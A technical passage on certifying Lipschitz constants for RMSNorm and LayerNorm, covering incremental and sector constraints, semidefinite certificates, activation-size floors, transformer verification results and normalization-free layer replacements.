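*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) allows a constraint to hold only for inputs in stated sets, and the two inputs can come from different sets. For normalization, if all inputs have an RMS of at least r, β falls to 1/√(r² + ε). If x is fixed and y can be anything, β = 2/(s(x) + √ε). If both inputs have an RMS of at most R, α can rise from 0 to ε/(R² + ε)^(3/2), but this is only about 10⁻⁶ for R = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶.

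A sector constraint relates each output to its own input instead of comparing two inputs. In their work on safety verification, Fazlyab and colleagues place a function in the sector from a to b if its graph lies between the lines ax and bx. RMSNorm multiplies x by 1/s(x). When the RMS lies between r and R, this multiplier is between a = 1/√(R² + ε) and b = 1/√(r² + ε), so

(N(x) − ax)·(N(x) − bx) = (1/s(x) − a)(1/s(x) − b)‖x‖² ≤ 0.

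For inputs with an RMS between 0.5 and 2, the output is between half and twice the input. This constraint helps enclose the set of possible outputs, especially when combined with ‖N(x)‖² ≤ d, which is also quadratic. Like the non-incremental constraint for ReLU, it still allows jumps in the output.

| Constraint | Inputs it covers | Slopes or multipliers | Weights a certificate may use |
|---|---|---|---|
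| Incremental | Any two | 0 to 1/√ε | One number per token |
| Incremental, with a floor | Two with RMS at least r | 0 to 1/√(r² + ε) | One number per token |
| Incremental, one input fixed | A known x and any y | 0 to 2/(s(x) + √ε) | One number per token |
| Sector | One with RMS from r to R | 1/√(R² + ε) to 1/√(r² + ε) | Any positive semidefinite matrix |

### Moving gain and centring into the neighbouring layers

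The property that N never reverses a change depends on unit gain. At x = (1, −1), the input change (0.02, −0.01) moves the output of N by about (0.005, 0.005). With gains of 1 and 4, the output moves by (0.005, 0.02) instead, and the dot product with the input change is 0.0001 − 0.0002 = −0.0001. Unequal gains also make the Jacobian asymmetric, so the layer is no longer the gradient of any function. Hoover and colleagues avoid the problem by using a single shared gain.

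The verifier can again merge the gains into the next linear layer by replacing its weight matrix W with WΓ, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains. It can then apply the constraint to N alone. Dehmamy and colleagues simplify their analysis in the same way.

For LayerNorm, let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean. LayerNorm is ΓN(Cx) plus the bias, and the verifier can merge C with the linear layer before it. When LayerNorm takes its input directly from the residual stream, C becomes a separate small linear layer on that branch. The constraint for N is the same, except that r is measured after centring.

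Adding a second copy of C after N can tighten the Lipschitz bound. It doesn't change the network's output, because N maps zero-mean inputs to zero-mean outputs, but it lets the certificate exclude output changes with a nonzero mean. For a two-entry LayerNorm with gains of 1 and 0, the constraint gives a bound of 0.854/√ε with C only before N and 0.707/√ε with C on both sides. The
second value is this layer's exact Lipschitz constant.

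### Using the constraint in a semidefinite program

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, can take in the constraint with little alteration. Suppose a network applies a linear layer W₀, then N, then a linear layer W₁. Let w be the change in its input, so that N receives the change W₀w. The program looks for the smallest ρ for which some nonnegative multiplier λ makes

‖W₁v‖² − ρ‖w‖² + 2λv·(βW₀w − v) ≤ 0

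for every w and v. As with the toy ReLU network, √ρ is then a valid Lipschitz bound.

A small case shows what the program gains over multiplying constants. Let the network's input be one number, which W₀ copies into the first of two entries while a bias sets the second, and let W₁ read only the second entry. The product of the constants is β. With λ = ½ the expression becomes

v₂² − ρw² + βwv₁ − v₁² − v₂² = −(v₁ − βw/2)² + (β²/4 − ρ)w²,

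which is never positive when ρ = β²/4. The bound is therefore β/2. For ε = 10⁻⁶ that is 500, compared with 1000 from the product. The true constant, for the least favourable bias, is about 192. The program halves the bound because it rules out a layer that turns a change in the first entry entirely into a change in the second. It doesn't reach 192 because the constraint also admits functions other than RMSNorm.

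### Why each token gets only one multiplier

LipSDP gives each neuron in a ReLU layer its own multiplier. The original method also allowed multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, but Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* that the lemma behind them is wrong and that only the separate multipliers are valid. For normalization, even separate multipliers are invalid because every output entry depends on every input entry.

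The inputs (70, 10) and (1, 1) show this in two dimensions. They differ by (69, 9), and their outputs differ by (0.4, −0.8). With a multiplier of 1 on the first entry and 4 on the second, the weighted dot product is 0.4 × 69 − 4 × 0.8 × 9 = −1.2. The constraint multiplies this number by β and then subtracts a positive amount, so it fails for every β. A program that used these multipliers could return a bound that the real layer violates.

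Multipliers that differ only slightly fail too. At an input (a, a) with ε negligible, a small change (u₁, u₂) moves the output in proportion to (u₁ − u₂, u₂ − u₁). With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, the weighted dot product is proportional to

(u₁ − u₂)(λ₁u₁ − λ₂u₂).

This is negative whenever u₁/u₂ lies between 1 and λ₂/λ₁, and such a change exists unless the two multipliers are equal. In a wider layer, the same argument applies to any two entries when the others are zero. Dehmamy and colleagues encounter the same restriction. Their proof that the energy falls requires the matrix that sets the step size to be a constant times the identity on the space their tokens occupy. Different tokens can still have different multipliers because the layer normalizes each token separately.

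Control theorists encounter the same limitation when they study optimization algorithms, where the unknown component is the gradient of a convex function. Michalowsky, Scherer and Ebenbauer (2019), in *Robust and structure exploiting optimization algorithms*, treat a diagonal matrix of second derivatives as additional structure that a designer can exploit. Normalization layers lack that structure, unlike ReLU layers. The sector constraint is not subject to this limitation, because N(x) is a multiple of x and the inequality holds in every direction separately. It can therefore use any positive semidefinite matrix of weights, as shown in the table above.

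The closest published constraints are those of Pauli and colleagues for GroupSort, which sorts the entries within each group, and for Householder activations, which reflect a vector when it falls on one side of a plane. Like RMSNorm, both activations act on whole groups of entries. Their constraints use one nonnegative multiplier times the identity for each group, plus extra terms that rely on something the activation leaves unchanged, such as the sum of a group for GroupSort. RMSNorm preserves no such sum, so it has no counterpart to these terms. Unlike RMSNorm, however, sorting can exactly reverse an input change. Sorting (2, 1) and (3, 0) in ascending order gives (1, 2) and (0, 3), so an input change of (1, −1) becomes an output change of (−1, 1).

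Their paper also shows how much the bound depends on the choice of constraint. Sorting two numbers never increases the distance between inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Rewriting the sort with ReLUs and applying the usual ReLU constraints gives a bound of √2 at best.

No published semidefinite certificate seems to include LayerNorm or RMSNorm. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) covers one of the widest ranges of layers, including convolutions, pooling, residual layers and GroupSort, but not normalization. The constraint for N is therefore derived from standard facts about convex functions and dot products, and nobody appears to have tried it on a trained transformer.

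Such a trial would face two obstacles. First, attention needs its own constraint. The one for softmax isn't enough, because attention multiplies the softmax weights by vectors that also change. Second, the program is large. A normalization layer adds only one multiplier per token, but the quadratic expression still involves every entry of every token. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer reduce the computation by working through the network one layer at a time, and they test the method on networks for small images.

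### Where the shape helps and where it doesn't

The clearest benefit comes from the map x − N(x), a residual connection whose branch subtracts the normalized vector. Suppose both inputs have an RMS of at least 1. A bound that uses only norms adds the constant of the identity, 1, to that of N, also at most 1, and gets 2. The shape constraint with β = 1 gives u·v ≥ ‖v‖², so

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² − 2u·v + ‖v‖² ≤ ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² ≤ ‖u‖².

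The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1. No smaller constant works for all these inputs, because lengthening a large vector x barely changes N(x), so with the residual connection the output changes by almost as much as x does.

The difference grows with depth. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) points out that a residual connection around a branch with constant 1 can double the bound at every layer, as in x + x. The doubling is real in that example, but for x − N(x) it comes only from how the bound is calculated. Suppose ten x − N(x) layers are applied in a row to inputs whose RMS is at least 11. Each layer lowers the RMS by about 1, so every layer's input has an RMS of at least about 2. Allowing a factor of 2 per layer gives a bound of 1024 for the whole stack. Using each layer's own lower limit on the RMS reduces the bound to about 6, and the shape constraint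 reduces it to 1.

The sign of the branch matters. For x + N(x), the constant at an RMS of 1 really is about 2, because the two changes point the same way. In a transformer, a weight matrix W usually follows the normalization. For x + WN(x), the ball that contains v gives the bound

‖I + βW/2‖ + β‖W‖/2,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. The bound from norms alone is 1 + β‖W‖, the form that Emadi uses for pre-norm layers. With β = 1, the shape constraint lowers the bound from 2 to 1 when W = −I and to 1.62 when W is a quarter turn in the plane. When W = I it doesn't lower the bound at all. How much it would help a trained model depends on how far the model's weights push against the residual stream, which nobody seems to have measured for this purpose.

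The shape constraint does not change the steepness at the origin. The table lists both bounds for x − N(x) with ε = 10⁻⁶, for different lower limits on the input RMS.

| Smallest RMS allowed | Bound from norms alone | Bound from the shape constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100.5 | 98.5 |
| 0 | 1001 | 999 |

The last column is exact to the precision shown, so no better constraint could lower it. At zero, N multiplies every small change by 1/√ε = 1000, and subtracting the result from the original change leaves a difference 999 times the size of the original. If a certificate has to cover pairs of inputs that are both close to zero, knowing the direction of the change barely lowers the bound.

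## Relying on a lower bound on activation size

The layer is steep near zero however a certificate describes its shape, so one way to get a much smaller constant is to show that no vector gets there. Suppose every vector that reaches the layer has an RMS of at least r. This lower bound is a norm floor. The effective scale is then at least √(r² + ε), and the Lipschitz constant over these vectors falls from max|γ|/√ε to at most

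max|γ| / √(r² + ε).

With unit gain and r = 0.4, the constant is 2.5. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹² changes this constant only in the fifth digit, but makes the worst-case constant more than 3,000 times larger. For LayerNorm, the lower bound applies to the RMS after the mean is subtracted, so it limits how close to equal the entries can be.

### How recent papers state the assumption

*Power Law Graph Attention* (Gokden, 2026) studies a language model that computes attention scores using a matrix generated from its input. In some trained models this matrix barely changes from one input to the next, so a program could compute it once and reuse it. To bound the error that reuse might cause, Gokden proves that LayerNorm's constant is at most max|γ|/√(v₀ + ε) when the variance of each vector's entries is at least v₀. The variance is r², so this is the formula above. Setting v₀ to zero gives the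 worst-case constant.

*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* studies when adding a block to a trained network lowers its error on new data. Its blocks are post-norm and compute N(z + h(z)), where h is the residual branch. The paper assumes that the Euclidean length of z + h(z) is at least some r_min > 0 for every input, every layer and every allowed setting of the weights. From this it gets a constant of 2·max|γ|·√d/r_min, which is twice the formula above with ε = 0. The √d converts length to RMS and affects how mild the assumption is. At a width of 4,096, a vector of length 1 has an RMS of 1/64, so r_min = 1 allows a constant of 64 for unit gain, and the paper's formula gives 128.

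Whether the length of a residual block's output z + h(z) has a positive lower bound depends on the branch h. If h(z) = Wz and the allowed weights include W = −I, the block can map every vector to zero. If h maps zero to zero and has a Lipschitz constant s below 1, the output is at least 1 − s times as long as z, so a positive lower bound on the length of z gives one for the output. The paper bounds each branch's Lipschitz constant but doesn't require it to be below 1.

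The paper applies the same assumption to LayerNorm, where it isn't enough, because a long vector with nearly equal entries can be short after centring. The lower bound would have to apply to the length of z + h(z) after centring.

Alternatively, the paper does without the lower bound on activation size and relies on ε, which gives a constant of 2·max|γ|/√ε. The factor of 2 comes from bounding two parts of the Jacobian separately, and the exact constant is half as large. This version covers LayerNorm as well as RMSNorm.

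Replacing an activation floor with ε has a fairly small effect on the paper's result because the constants appear only inside a logarithm. With unit gain, the paper's formulas give a constant of 5 for an RMS floor of 0.4 and 632 for ε = 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 126. Over 60 layers, the replacement adds about 290 to the logarithm, and the amount of training data the theorem requires grows in proportion to that logarithm. In a certificate, the constants multiply, so the same replacement makes the bound about 10¹²⁶ times larger.

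### A set with a hole in it

A bound on the Jacobian proves a Lipschitz constant only if it holds at every point on the straight line between any two inputs being compared. Emadi uses this argument for attention, on the set of inputs where every token's RMS is at most a given limit. That set is convex, so the line between any two of its members stays inside it.

A lower bound on activation size excludes a region around zero, but the line segment between two large vectors can still pass through that region, as the segment from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) does. A proof that applies the Jacobian bound for large vectors along the whole segment is therefore incomplete.

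The missing step can matter, for example in LayerNorm with two entries, unit gain and ε = 10⁻⁵. After centring, every vector has the form (δ, −δ), so any remaining small change is parallel to the vector, and the layer multiplies it by ε/s³. Above a floor of 0.4, this factor never exceeds 0.00016. But the layer sends (0.4, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.4) to almost exactly (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the true constant is 2.5, about 16,000 times larger, because nearly all of the output change happens between the two points, below the floor.

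For RMSNorm with at least two entries, a path can go around the hole around zero. The shortest path is at most π/2 times as long as the straight line between the endpoints, so integrating along it gives a valid constant that is up to 57 percent too large. The two-point bound avoids this overestimate because it depends only on the endpoints.

Gokden also points out that the set isn't convex and closes the gap with a different argument. Normalization keeps a centred vector's direction and changes only its length. Fix the lengths of two such vectors, let L = 1/√(v₀ + ε), and consider

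L²‖x − y‖² − ‖N(x) − N(y)‖².

The constant L is valid if this quantity is never negative. The quantity is linear in the cosine of the angle between the vectors and is smallest when they point the same way. The vectors then lie on a single ray from zero, so the segment between them stays above the floor and the usual derivative argument applies. Gokden verified several other properties of LayerNorm with the proof checker Lean but not this constant, so the two-point bound is a useful independent proof of it.

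The test-risk paper derives its constant directly from the lower bound without discussing the path between activations. The constant is still valid for RMSNorm because its factor of 2 is more than enough to cover the extra length of a path around the excluded region near zero.

### Assumed, measured and proved floors

A theorem that assumes a lower bound on activation size is true even if no real network satisfies the bound. Applying it to a particular network requires establishing the bound for that network, and the easiest way to get a number is to measure the network's activations.

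Than's argument requires large variances, and he relies on measurements of this kind to support it. He trained a ten-layer ReLU network and the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, and recorded the variance of the inputs at each layer. The variance rose well above 1 in several layers.

The factors by which ResNet18's 20 batch-normalization layers scale a change multiplied to about 10⁻²⁵. This figure is reasonable for batch normalization, which divides by stored constants after training. LayerNorm instead computes a new denominator for every vector, including vectors unlike any in the training data. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the worst-case scaling factors of 20 LayerNorms multiply to 10⁵⁰.

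Gokden's measurements are closer to what a certificate needs because they use the smallest variance instead of a typical one. He ran eight prompts of 32 to 43 tokens through a five-layer model with 110 million parameters. For the LayerNorms after attention and after the feed-forward network, the smallest variances gave constants between 0.51 and 23. Using ε = 10⁻⁶ alone would give a constant of 1,000 times the largest gain. Combined with bounds for the other layers, the measured constants limited the change in the model's output scores to 7.3 × 10⁴⁶ times the change in the reused matrix. Most of this factor comes from the attention and feed-forward bounds, so a good lower bound on the variance isn't enough to make the certificate tight.

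Gokden calls the result a proxy and not a certificate, partly because the smallest variance among the sampled vectors doesn't bound the variances on the path between them. His lemma removes this problem for the normalization layer taken alone, since it requires a floor only at the two endpoints. A more serious problem is that the eight prompts don't cover the longer texts produced as the model generates new tokens, and a vector from one of those could be smaller than any in the sample. In a different LayerNorm of the same model, 14 of the 35,840 recorded vectors had exactly equal entries and therefore zero variance, so that layer has no positive floor.

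A large sample can support a statistical bound. If n independently drawn vectors all have size above r, then with 95 percent confidence at most about 3/n of the vectors from the same source fall below r. For a million vectors, that is about three in a million. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, which weakens the claim. An attacker who chooses the input can also look for the exceptions, so a certificate against such an attacker needs a lower bound that holds for every admissible input.

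Sometimes a verifier can prove a lower bound by checking every case. In a pre-norm language model that adds nothing to its token embeddings, the first normalization layer can receive only one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The smallest RMS among these vectors is an exact lower bound for all texts. After the first attention layer, there are far too many possible vectors to list, so the verifier has to reason from a known vector and a limit on how far the activation can move from it.

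### A proof at width 768

Suppose the vector reaching an RMSNorm has 768 entries and an RMS of 0.5 on the nominal (original) input. Its Euclidean length is 0.5 × √768 ≈ 13.86. An attacker can add any perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 2.77 to this vector.

By the triangle inequality, the perturbation can't shorten the vector by more than its own length. A length of 2.77 is an RMS of 2.77/27.71, or just under 0.1, so the RMS stays above 0.4. With unit gain and ε = 10⁻⁵, the constant for any two vectors the attacker can produce is therefore at most

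1 / √(0.16 + 0.00001) = 2.5,

compared with 316 from ε alone. The same calculation works for LayerNorm if 0.5 is the RMS after centring, because subtracting the mean never lengthens a perturbation.

The proof fails if the perturbation is large enough. With a limit of 13.9 instead of 2.77, the attacker can cancel the vector completely, since its length is only 13.86. The lower bound then drops to zero and the constant returns to 316. The zero vector is now a possible input, and the layer amplifies small changes there by 316, so the larger constant is not an artifact of using the triangle inequality.

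### When one of the inputs is known

A floor on both inputs is unnecessary when one of them is known. Let x be the nominal vector, y any other vector, and N the layer with unit gain. The two-point bound has a factor of 2/(s(x) + s(y)), and leaving out s(y) can only make this factor larger, so

‖N(x) − N(y)‖ ≤ 2‖x − y‖ / s(x).

This bound is anchored, meaning it holds between one fixed input and every other input y. Other gains γ multiply it by at most max|γ|. It requires no lower bound on the size of y, and ε can be arbitrarily small. In the width-768 example, the anchored constant is 2/0.5 = 4 for perturbations of any size.

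If the verifier also has a lower bound on the size of y, the two-point bound gives a smaller anchored constant. The table shows both kinds of constant for the example, using the lower bound that still holds at each perturbation size.

| Largest perturbation (Euclidean) | RMS floor | Constant for any two possible vectors | Constant between the nominal vector and any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
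| 6.93 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 12.47 | 0.05 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 13.58 | 0.01 | 96 | 3.9 |
| 13.9 | none | 316 | 4.0 |

The anchored bound never diverges, but it is hardly informative for a perturbation as long as the vector itself. For the smallest perturbation, the anchored constant limits the output change to 6.2, and the largest possible change is about 5.6. For the largest perturbation, the limit is about 55.3, but no two outputs can be more than 55.4 apart, because every output has a length of at most 27.7.

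Certifying robustness around one known input therefore doesn't require a lower bound on activation size. The verifier runs the model once on that input and records s(x) at every normalization layer. The comparison at each of these layers is then between a known vector and an unknown one, so the anchored bound applies throughout the network. The same method works for a thousand test images if the verifier certifies each one separately.

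A claim about any two unknown inputs does need a floor if its constant is to stay well below 1/√ε. One example is incremental stability, a property that engineers want from some control systems: any two runs of the system draw closer together over time, whatever their starting points. Anchoring both runs to a known third one isn't enough. If y and z are two unknown vectors near x, the anchored bound gives

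‖N(y) − N(z)‖ ≤ 2(‖x − y‖ + ‖x − z‖) / s(x).

This limits the distance between the outputs, but the limit doesn't shrink as y approaches z. Near zero, normalization can still increase the distance between two almost equal vectors by a factor of 1/√ε, and only a lower bound on activation size rules this out.

### How floors depend on one another across depth

The width-768 example limited the perturbation at the input of the normalization layer. In a deep network, the attacker changes the input of the whole model, and the verifier has to work out how large the change could be at each layer. That depends on how much the earlier normalization layers amplify it, which depends on their floors. The verifier can't use floors to compute a constant for the whole network and then use that constant to justify the same floors.

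The verifier avoids this circularity by working forward one layer at a time, using only results from earlier layers at each step. At each layer, it subtracts the largest possible error from the nominal RMS to get a lower bound on the RMS, uses that to bound the error after the layer, and passes the error bound to the next layer.

Suppose a network without residual connections alternates RMSNorm with linear maps of norm 1. On the nominal input, the vector reaching each RMSNorm has an RMS of 0.5, and ε is 10⁻⁵. The attacker can cause an error with an RMS of 0.01 at the first RMSNorm. The table shows how this error propagates through the network under the two-point bound.

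| RMSNorm | Largest error reaching it (RMS) | RMS floor | Constant for any two possible vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.480 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.459 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.414 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.312 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 0.464 | 0.036 | 27 |
| 7 | 1.73 | none | 316 |

The error bound roughly doubles at each layer at first, because the layer divides by about 0.5. As the bound grows, it lowers the floor, which makes the next error bound grow faster. The floor is still well above zero at the fifth layer, close to zero at the sixth, and gone at the seventh. Halving the initial error preserves the floor for only one more layer. To keep a floor through 60 such layers, the initial error would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹.

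The floors also depend on the perturbation size the verifier chose at the start, so a verifier looking for the largest safe perturbation has to guess a size, carry it through the network, check whether the final bound is small enough, and repeat with a larger or smaller guess. The method for bounding the errors also affects the floors. Interval bounds, which track each entry's range separately, can fail to give a floor where this calculation would give one.

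For robustness around the nominal input, the anchored bound still holds when activation size has no lower bound. In this network it allows a factor of at most 4 per layer, or about 10³⁶ over 60 layers, while the worst-case constant gives 10¹⁵⁰. Both are too large to certify anything useful, but the worst-case figure is so much larger because it ignores the known input.

A positive lower bound keeps each constant moderate, but the product of the constants can still grow with depth unless the bound is high enough. Emadi shows that a product of LayerNorm Jacobians shrinks geometrically with depth if max|γ|/s(x) is at most 1 − η at every token and every layer, for some fixed η between 0 and 1. With unit gain, every effective scale s(x) would have to exceed 1 by a fixed margin. The result covers only the normalization layers, not the attention and feed-forward layers between them, and Emadi did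 not test whether trained models meet the condition.

### Building a floor into the network

A designer can also guarantee a lower bound, for example by appending an entry with a fixed value c to each vector before RMSNorm. The RMS of the longer vector is then at least |c|/√(d + 1), however small the other entries are. At width 768, a lower bound of 0.4 requires c = 11.1.

For the original 768 entries, adding the fixed entry has the same effect as raising ε, because it adds c² to the sum of squares in the denominator. Apart from a tiny change in the gain, the result is an ordinary RMSNorm with ε of about 0.16. The constant falls to 2.5 for all inputs, but a vector with an RMS of 0.5 produces an output about 22 percent smaller, so the designer would have to train the model with the extra entry from the start. If the entry is in the residual stream, the guarantee holds only if no sublayer writes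 to it.

A single entry fixed at c doesn't work for LayerNorm, because the other entries could all equal c, and centring would then make every entry zero. Two entries fixed at c and −c do work, because their squared distances from the mean always add up to at least 2c². The RMS after centring is therefore at least |c|·√(2/(d + 2)).

Another option is to divide by the RMS or by 0.4, whichever is larger. Ordinary vectors, with an RMS of at least 0.4, then get exactly the output they would get with ε = 0, and the layer multiplies smaller ones by 2.5. This is equivalent to moving each vector to the nearest point in a ball of RMS radius 0.4 and multiplying the result by 2.5. Moving two vectors to their nearest points in a ball never increases the distance between them, so the Lipschitz constant is 2.5 for all inputs, without any proof about earlier layers.

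The floor has to go in the denominator of the normalization. Stretching short vectors to an RMS of 0.4 instead would require dividing by their current length, so that step would be as steep near zero as the normalization it was meant to protect.

A lower bound on the denominator prevents the layer from scaling very small vectors up to normal size. A network that uses LayerNorm to turn a tiny difference between two numbers into +1 or −1 could no longer do so for differences well below the bound. The effect on a trained model depends on how often its vectors fall below the bound.

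## Taking the division out of the certified part

Proving a lower bound on activation size leaves the normalization layer unchanged, but the proof must cover every vector that reaches the layer. The alternative is to exclude the division from the certificate. A designer can train a network whose layers never divide by the size of their input. Someone verifying an existing model can instead start the guarantee after the division, from the normalized vectors.

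### Why an early verifier dropped the standard deviation

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verification method for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. The method bounds every number in the network above and below by linear functions of the altered word vectors, and updates these bounds at each operation. For LayerNorm's denominator, those operations are squaring each centred entry, averaging the squares, adding ε and taking the square root.

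The method loses precision in the squaring step. It bounds x² from below by a tangent line, which must stay nonnegative because a square root follows. The tangent at d is 2dx − d², which equals −d² at x = 0. If the range of a centred entry includes zero, only the flat tangent at d = 0 qualifies, so the lower bound on that square is zero. When this happens to every entry, only ε keeps the denominator above zero.

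For example, suppose a vector has 768 centred entries, each 0.5 or −0.5, and an attacker can add any change with a Euclidean length of at most 0.6. Any single entry can move by almost 0.6, so every entry's range includes zero. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the method then gives a lower bound of only 0.0032 on the effective scale. But the attacker can't move all the entries that far at once. By the triangle inequality, the RMS stays above 0.478, about 150 times that bound.

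Shi and colleagues therefore removed the division and kept only γ ⊙ (x − m) + β. With unit gain, this layer's Lipschitz constant is 1. They trained small transformers on two collections of text labelled positive or negative, using standard LayerNorm, this modified version or no normalization. The table gives the average certified radius when an attacker changes one word's vector, and the average distance to the nearest real word that changes the prediction.

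| Data and depth | Normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 |
| | Centring only | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 |
| | None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | Standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 |
| | Centring only | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 |
| | None | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.0 |
| SST, 1 layer | Standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 |
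| | Centring only | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.7 |
| | None | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.6 |
| SST, 2 layers | Standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.6 |
| | Centring only | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.6 |
| | None | 83.5% | 0.306 | 0.6 |

Removing the division made the certified radius roughly 25 to 100 times larger and changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. The radii understate the difference, because label-changing words are much farther away in the standard models. For the one-layer Yelp models, the certified radius is 0.13 percent of the distance to the nearest label-changing word with standard LayerNorm and 48 percent with centring only. The distances are probably larger in the standard models because those models normalize right after the embedding layer, so large embeddings do no harm.

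Centring contributed little, since the models without any normalization did about as well. These models have at most two layers, while those in the main experiments have up to three, so the experiment doesn't show that deeper models can do without the division. Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because the methods of the time couldn't certify them tightly.

Verifiers today can process the division. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, ran CROWN, a widely used linear bounding method, through whole blocks of the language model GPT-2 small, including their LayerNorms. But CROWN still bounds one operation at a time, which makes its bounds loose for LayerNorm. Ataei shows that when a vector of GPT-2's width, 768, moves within a ball, an entry-by-entry bound on how much the curved part of its variance can grow is 767 times the true maximum.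 As in the example above, this is because the bound allows every entry to make its largest move at once.

In Ataei's test, a linear approximation missed part of a block's response, and CROWN overestimated that part by a factor of about 100. The activation function and the products of attention weights and values accounted for 79 to 92 percent of the predicted excess, so LayerNorm was not the main cause. The perturbations were at most 0.2 percent of a token vector's length, so every vector's norm floor stayed well above zero. The division could matter more for larger perturbations.

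### Replacing the layer with one that never divides

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, wanted transformers that train stably, and blamed LayerNorm's unbounded Jacobian for some of the instability. Their replacement, CenterNorm, computes

γ ⊙ (d/(d − 1))·(x − m) + β.

With unit gain, CenterNorm's Lipschitz constant is d/(d − 1), which Qi and colleagues round to 1. The rounding is harmless for their purpose, but a certified bound can't be rounded down. At a width of 768, the constants of 24 such layers multiply to about 1.03. Dropping the factor d/(d − 1) from the layer would make its constant exactly 1.

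LipsFormer also replaces ordinary dot-product attention because, as Kim and colleagues proved, it has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The new version divides each query, key and value vector v by √(‖v‖² + ε), which puts the division back in a different layer. Qi and colleagues' bound for this attention is proportional to 1/√ε. With ten tokens, weight matrices of norm 1, both scaling factors set to 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 218,000, far worse than the 1,000 for a single LayerNorm.

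A small LipsFormer with 24 million parameters reached 83.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, compared with 82.7 percent for the similar model it builds on. In a shorter comparison, the version with CenterNorm reached 81.6 percent, the version without normalization reached 80.3 percent, and the version with LayerNorm failed to converge. That failure is weak evidence about LayerNorm in general, because Qi and colleagues trained without the usual gradual increase in the learning rate and had changed several other parts of the model.

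A more basic problem with LipsFormer as a certificate is that its Lipschitz bound is guaranteed only at the start of training, because nothing keeps the weights within the assumed limits afterwards. Qi and colleagues note that a designer could constrain the weights throughout training.

In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) trained an image classifier for certification. They replaced attention with a shift operation that moves some channels to neighbouring positions. They also replaced group normalization with CenterNorm, without the factor d/(d − 1), so the layer's constant is max|γ|. Their training loss includes the model's computed Lipschitz bound. A normalization layer with ε = 10⁻⁶ would multiply that bound by up to 1,000, and training could reduce that factor only by shrinking the gain.

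They certified a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The rule from Luo and colleagues requires a margin of at least 0.2 times the Lipschitz constant for this radius.

| Test set | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipShiFT | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| | CertViT, an earlier vision transformer | 75.1% | 33.1% |
| | Best convolutional network listed | 87.0% | 78.1% |
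| Tiny ImageNet | LipShiFT | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| | CertViT | 36.3% | 2.3% |
| | Best convolutional network listed | 48.4% | 37.0% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and certifies at this radius. LipShiFT does much better than the earlier certified transformer but trails the best convolutional network by 9 to 13 points.

Training randomly drops some activations, and Menon and colleagues multiply the final Lipschitz constant by the fraction kept, as an empirical adjustment. This is valid only if the deployed network multiplies the same activations by that fraction. Otherwise the computed constant is too small and the certified accuracy may be too high, so this step needs checking before anyone relies on these figures.

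Other replacements act on each entry separately. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduces Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which computes γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β with a learned scalar α. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so the Lipschitz constant is |α|·max|γ|. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes a search for a better function that led to Derf, which computes erf(αx + s). The error function, erf, is a rescaled version of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Derf's slope is at most 2|α|/√π, or about 1.13|α|. The paper reports that Derf outperforms LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT on images, speech and DNA sequences.

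*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) studies a substitute closer to normalization, the dynamic inverse square root unit. It uses RMSNorm's formula for one entry but replaces the other entries' contribution to the sum of squares with a constant c. The entry x then becomes √d·x/√(x² + c), whose slope is at most √(d/c), or about 1 when c is near d. The constant limits the slope as a norm floor would.

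| Replacement | Output before gain and bias | Lipschitz constant for unit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Centring only | x − m | 1 |
| CenterNorm as in LipsFormer | (d/(d − 1))·(x − m) | d/(d − 1) |
| Dynamic Tanh | tanh(αx) | \|α\| |
| Derf | erf(αx + s) | 1.13\|α\| |
| Inverse square root unit | √d·x/√(x² + c) | √(d/c) |

Elementwise functions are convenient for a verifier. DyT's slopes lie between 0 and |α| before the gain, so LipSDP can treat it like any other activation and give each entry its own multiplier. Separate multipliers would be invalid for RMSNorm. Outside verification, *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses DyT in toy language models because it makes a block's Jacobian easier to compute.

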